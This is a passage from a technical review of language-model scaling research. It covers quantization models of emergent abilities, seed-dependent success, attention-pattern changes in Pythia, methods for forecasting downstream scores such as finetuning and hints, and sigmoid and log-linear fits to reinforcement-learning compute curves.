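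Using p¹⁰ as the chance of getting a ten-token answer right assumes that the model predicts every token with the same probability p, but these probabilities can differ. Suppose a model gets the first token right with probability 0.1 and each of the other nine with probability 0.99. It answers correctly 9% of the time. If it abruptly learns to predict the first token with probability 0.9, its score rises to 82%. The jump comes from a sudden change in one prediction, so scoring each token separately would show the change too.

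### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests how abrupt learning can produce a smooth loss curve. It proposes that a model's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, and that the model learns the most frequently used ones first. If the frequencies follow a power law, the loss does too.

1. Rank the quanta by how often the training text calls for them, and suppose that the share of tokens needing the kth is proportional to k^(−(1+α)).
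2. Suppose that each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. A model that has learned the first n then has an excess loss proportional to the sum of all the remaining frequencies, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α).
3. If the number of quanta a model can learn is proportional to its parameter count N, the excess loss falls as N^(−α).

The nth quantum removes about α/n of the remaining excess loss. With α at 0.35, that is 3.5% for the tenth quantum, 0.35% for the hundredth and 0.035% for the thousandth. A model can therefore gain a rarely used ability without a visible step in its total loss.

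Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. They also used a language model's gradients to sort its behavior into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow a power law matching the measured exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), however, finds that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The theory may also underestimate the exponent for data. It gives α/(1+α), which is 0.26 for the refitted Chinchilla α of 0.348, but the refitted data exponent is 0.366.

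The other doubt is about how abruptly networks learn. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, from 2024, supports the theory by deriving a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions. But its model suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, rather than one at a time.

### Same size, different outcomes

Most scaling studies train one model at each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from that of the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the training data. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect a network as much as replacing all of them with new random values.

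Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the models split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average score rose more gradually. The share of models that succeeded also rose more gradually, except for an abrupt step at three layers, where the first successes appeared. Most models succeeded only at a larger size.

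To see how this affects an ordinary scaling graph, suppose that successful models score 80% and failed ones score zero, and that the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many seeds | Possible scores from one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 8% | 0% or 80% |
| Second | 30% | 24% | 0% or 80% |
| Third | 60% | 48% | 0% or 80% |
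| Largest | 90% | 72% | 0% or 80% |

A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 71% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 80%, which could come at any of the three increases in size. The researcher also has a 25% chance of seeing a larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded. In a similar counting task, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose scores jumped with size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

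They checked whether scoring caused the split by replacing exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. The models still fell into two groups. This bears on a question left open by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's work, in which, according to Zhao and colleagues, 8% of the BIG-Bench datasets with the sharpest jumps still showed those jumps under other metrics.

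For a test closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, reset the final attention layer and the output layer, and trained the models further on different mixes of news and MMLU questions. They used 80 seeds for each mix.

- With 5% MMLU questions, most models of 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero. This is worse than guessing, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format.
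- With 10%, these models split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above.
- With more than 20%, all of them scored around chance or better.
- Models of 1.5 billion parameters already did so with 10%.

The split at 10% therefore mostly separates models that had learned the answer format from those that had not, and learning the format is a modest ability. The 80 models were also partly reset copies of one trained model, not separate runs from scratch. But the experiment compares the two kinds of loss directly. The loss on MMLU answers fell into two groups (p < 0.001), while the general training loss formed a single smooth peak. Overall loss did not separate the models in the same way, even though they differed sharply in one ability.

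### What changes inside the model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the internal change behind such differences. They used Pythia, a family of public models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the model reads a string of tokens twice, the second time without the last token, which it has to predict. They counted the ability as present once the correct token became the model's most likely choice.

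All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned the task, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from seed to seed. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Because this probability is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring cannot account for the jump. But for most of training, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so the change could have been gradual within that interval.

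The jump coincided with a change in some attention heads. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterward, one attended to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy. Baherwani and colleagues transplanted these attention patterns to test whether they caused the improvement.

1. They took the saved copies from just before and just after the ability appeared.
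2. They ran the same prompt through the later copy and recorded the attention pattern of each head.
3. They ran the prompt through the earlier copy with one head's pattern replaced by the recorded one, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. They repeated this for every head.
4. They replaced the patterns of up to 16 heads with the largest effects at the same time.

With the new patterns in place, the earlier copy recovered most of the later one's performance, although its parameters were unchanged. The results were similar on three other tasks: repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

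The transplant result is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, but it may partly reflect one prompt rather than the task in general, because the team chose the heads for their effect on that prompt. When they compared the 16 most important heads for different prompts in the copying task, the average overlap was 0.23, where 1 would mean identical sets, compared with 0.05 for heads picked at random. Results on different prompts also jumped at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the result for any one of them.

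### How longer context delays learning

Real text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed tasks where they knew which tokens the model should attend to. One task used cellular automata, rows of colored cells in which each cell's next color depends on its current color and the colors of its two neighbors. The model read 16 rows in sequence and had to infer which of 256 rules produced them.

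Lengthening the rows from 4 cells to 256 increased the context from 64 tokens to 4,096, though each new cell still depended on only three others. The loss fell smoothly with short rows, but with long rows it stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly. With 512 cells, or 8,192 tokens, no model made progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased the attention heads toward the right cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps whatever the length. The difficulty was in finding the relevant tokens, and once the models attended to them, they learned the rest quickly.

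In the second task, the model had to tell whether certain bits in a string contained an odd or even number of ones. With 8-bit strings, it learned the task no matter how many bits determined the answer. With 32-bit strings, it almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 steps unless the answer depended on just one bit or on all of them.

More attention heads helped in both tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. But at a fixed width, the automata task also required heads above a minimum size. These results complicate the argument for using fewer heads to save compute at long contexts, which was based on comparisons of average loss.

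A longer context may give a trained model more evidence for its answer, but it can delay learning during training because the model has more places to search before it learns which tokens matter. The synthetic tasks may exaggerate this delay because their attention patterns depend on fixed positions. Baherwani and colleagues note that patterns that depend on content, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently.

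### What would bend the total loss curve?

None of these studies fitted the exponent of the total loss separately below and above the scale at which an ability appears, so they do not rule out a change in the exponent there. A rough calculation suggests how often a new ability would have to help to cause a noticeable change. In the invented law above, raising compute from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.13 nats. To make that drop 10% larger, the ability would have to lower the average loss by another 0.013 nats. If it lowered the loss by 1 nat on each token where it helped, it would have to help on 1.3% of all tokens. Repeated names and phrases may be that common in ordinary text, but working exploits for software flaws are far rarer.

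Even a common ability would lower the loss curve only once, without necessarily changing its slope afterward. Under the quantization model, the exponent would change permanently only if the remaining skills, as a group, followed a different power law of frequency from those already learned, so one new skill would not be enough. A formula called a broken power law can describe such a bend.

A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a model has gained no new abilities. A developer who watched only the total loss would probably have missed most of the abilities in these experiments. Loss on just the relevant tokens gives more warning, as in the BIG-Bench tasks where it improved before the scores did. But in the Pythia experiments, even the probability of the right token gave little indication that an ability was about to appear.

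Whether the same holds for frontier models is uncertain. The seed studies stop at 1.5 billion parameters, and Du and colleagues trained only one model as large as 32 billion. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters in its main network, is more than 1,300 times the size of the largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues tested. No developer could afford to train a model of that size with dozens of seeds. On simple tasks, larger models succeeded more reliably, which suggests that luck matters less as models grow. But the abilities of most concern in a frontier model are those it can only just manage, and in the small experiments, the seed mattered most for abilities of that kind.

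## Can the compute at which an ability appears be predicted?

Once a family of models scores clearly above chance on a test, researchers can often forecast the score of a model several times larger to within a few percentage points. Forecasting when scores will first rise above chance is harder, because scores below that point show almost no trend to extrapolate. The best methods for this make the test easier for small models, by finetuning them on the task or showing them part of the solution.

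### From compute to loss to score

The two-step method starts with an ordinary scaling law, L = E + A·C^(−α), fitted to small models and extended to the compute of the planned one. A second curve then converts loss into a score. Researchers often use a sigmoid, which starts flat, rises steeply and levels off:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score at high loss, which is chance level on a multiple-choice test, and a + b is the highest score the curve allows. L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise, and k sets how steep the rise is. Meta used a version of this method for its Llama 3 models, using the loss on correct answers instead of the loss on general text, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

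The table below applies the sigmoid to the invented law used earlier, L = 1.5 + 100 · C^(−0.1), for a test with four options (b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 20). The last two columns differ only in where the rise is centered.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss (nats) | Score if L₀ = 2.0 | Score if L₀ = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.29 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| 10²² | 2.13 | 30.1% | 25.7% |
| 10²³ | 2.00 | 62.1% | 33.8% |
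| 10²⁴ | 1.90 | 91.4% | 63.2% |

On a test of 1,000 questions, luck alone moves a score near chance by about 1.4 points. A developer whose largest model used 10²¹ FLOP therefore cannot tell the two curves apart, although they differ by 28 points at 10²³. Errors in the loss forecast also affect the predicted score. If the forecast at 10²³ FLOP is 0.02 nats too high, the predicted score in the third column falls from 62% to 55%, while the same error at 10²¹ FLOP barely changes the predicted score.

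### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early forecasts. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase from models that used at most 1/10,000 of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was close to the fitted curve.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. The formula skips the loss and relates compute directly to the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed:

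average of −log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows an accurate forecast for the third-easiest group. It describes the forecasts for the other groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The fit uses only problems that every model in it solved at least once in many attempts. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries would score about zero on a test that allows one try, but its pass rate can still go into the fit. So OpenAI was extending a trend in something small models could already do occasionally. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had scored worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A curve fitted to the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

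### From compute straight to score

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple tested the direct method on a larger scale. Their formula has the same shape as the one for HumanEval:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the test score as a fraction, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves −log Q, which is the same as taking the square root of Q. A score of 1% then becomes 10%, and further tenfold increases in compute raise it to 32%, 56% and 75%. The curve has only two constants to fit, and it rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

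The team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main fits they held the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, because two models with the same compute but different ratios can score differently. For each of 12 tests, they fitted a curve to the scores of runs of at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, the math word problems.

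In a separate comparison, the direct formula's predictions were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 4.4 to 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the loss forecast that grow in the second step. That may be only part of the reason, because the two-step curves also fit the smaller training runs less well on average.

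For other ratios, they replace the right-hand side with A/N^α + B/D^β, which resembles the Chinchilla formula without its floor. This version's predictions were off by 1.8 points on runs that were larger than those used in the fit or had a ratio of 160.

The formula describes how an ability grows after it has appeared. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance, and they report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a compute threshold that differs by task. When they switched the training data to C4, a collection of general web text, the models stayed at chance on mathematics and code at every amount of compute tested.

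### Why another study found order in only 39% of tasks

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). Scores on the other 28 changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, fell as models improved, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

They counted the score as predictable if the score and the loss, each after a simple transformation, lay on a straight line: f(y) = a·g(x) + b, where y is the score and x is the loss on some validation text.

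The choice of validation text could change how loss related to test scores. When loss was measured on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on another collection, RedPajama, followed the same curve of score against loss on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at any given loss. RedPajama contains code, so training on it presumably lowers the loss on code without helping much with common sense. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, switching the validation text from C4 to code reversed which training collection looked better.

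Details of the experiment also affected whether a trend appeared. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one team's models but followed a clear trend in another's, and the two teams had used different numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar to reveal one.

| | Krajewski and colleagues | Lourie and colleagues |
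|---|---|---|
| Tests | 12 popular benchmarks | 46 tasks, including some from BIG-Bench |
| Models | One training recipe, mostly at one token-to-parameter ratio | Models from earlier studies, trained on several collections of text |
| Score plotted against | Training compute | Loss on a chosen validation text |
| Formula | S-shaped | Straight line after a transformation |
| Scores near chance | Left out of the fit | Included |
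| Measure of success | Error on models up to 6.7 times larger | Shape of the trend |

Both results can therefore be right. Lourie and colleagues class a score as unpredictable if it stays at chance and then rises sharply, but an S-shaped curve may fit such a score well once several models are past the start of the rise. Krajewski and colleagues also avoided most of the variation in data and method that caused trends to reverse. A developer with a fixed recipe and a test that scales predictably is in a similar position. Someone forecasting a new ability from other people's models is closer to the situation that Lourie and colleagues describe, and cannot be sure that the test is among the 39%.

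### Signals other than average loss

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used about 100 public models instead of training their own. Their method has three steps.

1. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common tests and looked for a few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three combinations covered about 97% of the variation, and the first, a measure of general ability, covered nearly 80%.
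2. Within each family, these measures rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute: S = θ·log C + ν, where S is the set of measures and each family has its own θ and ν.
3. They fitted a sigmoid from S to the error rate on a harder task, using weaker models, and tested it on stronger ones.

They used models weaker than Llama-2 7B to predict scores on several tasks known for sudden jumps, and models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, acting over many steps.

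An ability has no single compute requirement because the lines in the second step differ between model families. Reaching 0.2 on the general measure takes about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in the Llama-2 family and 4.7 × 10²² in Qwen1.5. BLOOM would need about 9 × 10²⁴, if its line continued far beyond its largest model. To forecast a new family, a researcher first has to measure a few of its smaller models.

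A model's predictions on a correct solution can also help forecast its abilities, even when it could not have written that solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, fed models solutions from an expert, which in their tests was a stronger model. At each token, they recorded how highly the model ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain it was. A weighted mix of these measurements ranked 18 reasoning models on tests left out of the fitting with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. Forecasts of a training run's later scores based on these measurements had about half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute, across an 18-fold range of compute.

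In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the formula with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 public training runs. It uses the scores from the first 20% of a new run and the model's probabilities for individual tokens to forecast the remaining scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for a sigmoid, even though the researchers gave the sigmoid the true future loss. On MMLU, a version that used only past scores had an error of 2.1 points, against 2.0 for the full network, so most of the gain there came from the run's past scores. The method forecasts the rest of a run already in progress, which is easier than forecasting the scores of a larger model whose training has not begun.

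### Forecasts from models still at chance

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the harder case, in which every available model scores near chance. They found that finetuning on a task makes the score start rising at a higher loss, so weaker models can score above chance. More finetuning examples raise that loss further. They used this trend to estimate the loss at which the score would start rising without finetuning.

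1. They described the score as flat until the loss reaches a threshold η, then rising in a straight line: score = A·max(η − L, 0) + B.
2. They finetuned saved copies of a small model on different numbers of examples, n, and saw where the rise began for each.
3. They fitted an "emergence law" to the results, η(n) = k·(log n)^a + c, where k, a and c are constants.
4. They set n to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without finetuning.

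They fitted the law with copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from the OpenLLaMA family and checked it against models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then removed the most advanced copies from the fit to see how early the method worked. On MMLU, the forecasts still succeeded with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the threshold. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

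A forecast counted as a success if it fell within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. As in the earlier loss-threshold example, an error of 0.1 nats can mean nearly five times the compute, so a forecast could count as a success even if its error in compute was larger than its lead. Forecasts that used all the small-model data had errors well below 0.1 nats. But on GSM8K, one of the earlier forecasts failed, even though the forecasts just before and after it succeeded.

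Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. Llama 2 models solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16%. Using the emergence law, the team predicted that performance would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They note that predicting about four times ahead falls far short of the 1,000 times in the GPT-4 report, which dealt with problems small models could sometimes solve. They also warn that finetuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

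### Easy questions and hard questions

An average score can stay flat while scores on individual questions change. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) sorted the 14,042 questions of MMLU into ten levels of difficulty and evaluated 56 models on each level. It scored models by the probability they gave to the right option, so that small changes would show.

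Performance on the hardest questions got worse with scale before it improved, while performance on the easiest improved, declined and then rose steadily. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly canceled out. Average performance began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions began rising steadily. Wu and Lo suggest that distractions in hard questions mislead models of intermediate scale. On one question about where heat "doesn't" flow from, small models assigned the right answer a probability of only 18% and favored the option that would be correct without the negation.

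Their forecasting method fits separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, then averages the two and converts the result into accuracy. They report that it predicted the later rise in accuracy on MMLU, an arithmetic test and a set of questions in Persian. They say other forecasts of emergence, including Ruan's, usually also use some models already past the threshold.

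Two features of the design call for caution. Wu and Lo located each threshold by eye after seeing the later results, which a real forecaster could not do. They also defined difficulty by how well the small models did. A very small model spreads its probability evenly over all the options, so its performance is about the same on every question. As models begin to prefer some options, performance will rise on questions where the preferred option is right and fall where it is wrong. Sorting questions by difficulty could therefore produce part of the opposing trends.

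### What score can a given budget reach?

Forecasting methods usually predict the performance of one model or one model family. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, after finetuning and other later training. It uses about 5,000 existing evaluations of public models and more than 2,000 new ones.

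They fitted a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute by quantile regression, which here penalizes the curve 49 times as much for being too low as for being too high. About 98% of the models therefore lie below the curve, whereas ordinary regression would draw it through the middle of the points. The curve shows what the best recipes achieve while giving little weight to a few extreme results.

To see whether the boundary moved over time, they fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, over four periods from mid-2022 to March 2025.

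| Test | Estimated attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Boundary between model generations |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Moved somewhat |
| BBH (hard tasks from BIG-Bench) | 70.0% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 53.9% | Moved upward |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Stable |
| MUSR (multistep reasoning) | 53.5% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | 56.3% | Stable |

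"Stable" means the share of newer models below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, too many newer models exceeded the boundary. Models released up to March 2026 also mostly stayed under the old boundaries, with MATH again the main exception.

A related analysis estimated attainable scores by model size. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimate rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept a clear advantage. Because the analysis compares models by size rather than compute, some of these gains may come from newer models training on far more text. Still, a forecast of when models will master a kind of mathematics can go out of date within a year, because later methods get more from the same pretraining. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new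 kind of recipe could shift the other boundaries in the same way.

### How large is the error near a threshold?

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, measured how badly forecasts miss when the small models score near zero. They used Delphi, a family of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without help, these models scored close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP, and the largest reached 25.9%.

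An ordinary sigmoid fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP underestimated the largest model's score by 13 points. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. A sigmoid fitted to just the three smallest models overestimated the score, so the direction of the error was also unpredictable.

To give small models a score worth fitting, the team added hints. They showed the model the first part of a worked solution, or a solution with some of its words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scored above 7%. They then fitted one formula to all the models and hint levels:

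score = max(F, b + (a − b)·σ(β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃))

σ is the sigmoid function, H is the amount of help, F is the score before the rise begins, and a and b are the upper and lower limits of the sigmoid. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. Using models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP and a stronger model's influence as the hint, the forecast for the largest Delphi model came within 3 points, at 1,000 times the compute of any model in the fit.

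Across GSM8K, the mathematics competition AIME and a set of expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The predictions for families other than Delphi used parameter count to extrapolate from smaller released models to larger ones. Hints also require a worked solution to each problem or a model that can already solve it, which may not exist for an ability that no model has yet shown.

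Even with the hidden-word and partial-solution hints, the formula missed the scores it was fitted to by about 3 points on average, so it cannot determine whether a model will cross a threshold that is closer than that to the forecast. A forecast error of 12 or 13 points can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. With a threshold of 20% on GSM8K, for example, the ordinary forecast of 13% or 14% would have placed the largest Delphi model below the threshold, while the van Adrichem and colleagues forecast, which was accurate to within 3 points, would have placed it above.

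## Do reasoning training and test-time compute follow the same laws?

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems raises scores smoothly as compute grows, and researchers can extrapolate the curves to about twice the compute. The scores level off toward a ceiling that a single training run can come close to, whereas pretraining loss falls slowly over many orders of magnitude of compute. Sampling more answers or letting a model reason for longer also raises scores gradually. Reasoning models have therefore added new resources that can be scaled, but none of the experiments below shows a change in how pretraining scales.

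### From loss to pass rate

In reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable tasks, researchers track the pass rate, the share of answers that the checking program accepts, instead of a loss. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must level off. It also covers only one kind of problem, whereas pretraining loss averages over many kinds of text. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 14.3% to 33.1%, but its score on a test of tool use fell from 30.9% to 22.7%.

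The most widely used formula for these curves comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. It is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on held-out problems and C is the compute spent on RL alone, which they measure in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). The other symbols describe the run:

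- R₀ is the pass rate before RL begins.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets the steepness. A larger B packs the rise into a narrower range of compute.

Well above the midpoint, the formula simplifies to R ≈ A − (A − R₀)·(C_mid/C)^B. The shortfall from the ceiling is then a power law in compute, as excess loss is in pretraining, with A in place of the loss floor. The exponent is much larger for RL. In the team's largest run B was 1.70, so late in the run, 1.5 times the compute was enough to halve the shortfall. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, halving the excess loss takes about 49 times the compute. RL on one model and one set of problems therefore uses up its gains quickly, but this does not make it the better investment, because pass rates and nats are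 different quantities.

### How well the curves extrapolate

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They tested the model every 100 training steps on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. Most comparisons between methods used up to 16,000 GPU-hours per run, and the largest run used 100,000. The table uses their fitted constants for that run.

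| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 (the midpoint) | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run followed the curve closely. At 50,000 GPU-hours, however, the model had already made 93% of its predicted gain, and the curve could rise at most three more percentage points before the run ended. Their other extrapolations also started late. They extended 8-billion-parameter runs from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours and a run of Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, from 16,000 to 45,000. In both cases, the fitted constants imply that about 90% of the gain came before the extrapolation began. These tests show that a developer can predict where a run will level off once it has made most of its gain, which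 is easier than predicting it from the early part of the run.

The predicted ceiling still depended on the formula. A power law with a ceiling, fitted to the same data, predicted that the largest run would eventually reach a pass rate of 100%, or 74% when the team left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times. Three runs of the same recipe produced ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences under 0.02 as noise.

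Some training recipes became unstable before performance reached a ceiling. A copy of DeepSeek's recipe did so after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers ran past the length limit. A rising sigmoid cannot represent a decline in performance, so developers have to watch for other warning signs, such as the share of answers cut off.

The ceiling, A, depends on both the model and the training recipe. In an early version of the recipe, calculating the model's last layer with higher-precision numbers raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, but moved the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300, so the longer-reasoning run looked worse until late in training. Scout had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of that model's RL compute. A run that levels off has therefore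 reached the limit for that model and recipe, and a different recipe may get further.

### A straight line fits too

Several teams use a simpler formula in which each multiplication of compute adds the same number of points:

R = R₀ + b · log(C/C_ref)

Here b is the slope, and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. The line would eventually exceed 100%, so it can hold only over a limited range.

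Cheng and colleagues fitted both formulas to two RL runs of Qwen3-14B, one on mathematics alone and one with 5,000 programming problems added. They fitted the first 200 steps, then continued the runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. They report an R² above 0.99 "on average" for both formulas, where 1 would be a perfect fit. That figure presumably refers to the curve of average scores, because the fits to the five individual tests range from 0.845 to 0.987.

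Both formulas extrapolated reliably for mathematics and for the average score, but less well for programming and planning. Neither fit better overall. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included programming problems leveled off as the sigmoid predicts. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. Cheng and colleagues also derive both from a simplified model of training, in which training changes how often the language model picks a strategy that works. In this derivation, too, each formula is only an approximation over a limited range of compute.

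If a straight line fits the data as well as a sigmoid, the sigmoid's midpoint is not by itself evidence of a threshold. Every sigmoid has a midpoint, and its position depends on the ceiling, which the data may not determine. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the first run's fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value allowed, and its midpoint was 4,170 GPU-hours, near the end of the fitted data. The run with programming problems had a fitted ceiling of 90.4% and a midpoint of 590 GPU-hours.

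The fitted midpoint can also depend on the unit of compute. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fitting the second run's scores against GPU-hours gave a midpoint of 8,930 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 48.5%. When Cheng and colleagues fitted the same scores against training steps, the midpoint was step 57 of 200 and the ceiling was 38.0%. A real change in the model would happen at the same point in the run whatever the unit. The rise around a midpoint is also gradual. With a B of 1.70, as in the largest run by Khatri and colleagues, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 13 times as much compute.

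### How pretraining affects the gains from RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, looked for one law covering both stages. Sweeping both is too expensive with ordinary language models, so they used chess. They pretrained small language models on the moves of human games, finetuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied RL to chess puzzles, with a reward only when every move was correct. Their law combines 36 training runs at four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters:

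R = f(L) + g(N, D) · log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute spent on RL. C_ref is a fixed reference level of RL compute, here 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term is the pass rate at C_ref, which rises as the pretraining loss falls. The second term is the straight-line formula, whose slope g depends on pretraining.

Better pretraining improved both terms. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the pass rate after RL strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99 as the reference level rose from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP. The slope increased mainly with the amount of pretraining text. In the team's fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

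The law's typical error on runs left out of the fit was 1.9 points. The error rose to 4.8 points when Shen and colleagues left out every 680-million-parameter run and predicted those runs from smaller models. The second figure is a better guide to the law's accuracy on larger models. The team also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text, saved 14 copies after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, and applied RL to them. Again, copies with lower loss had higher pass rates, and copies trained on more tokens had steeper slopes. This check used only one model size, so it could not test the effect of parameter count.

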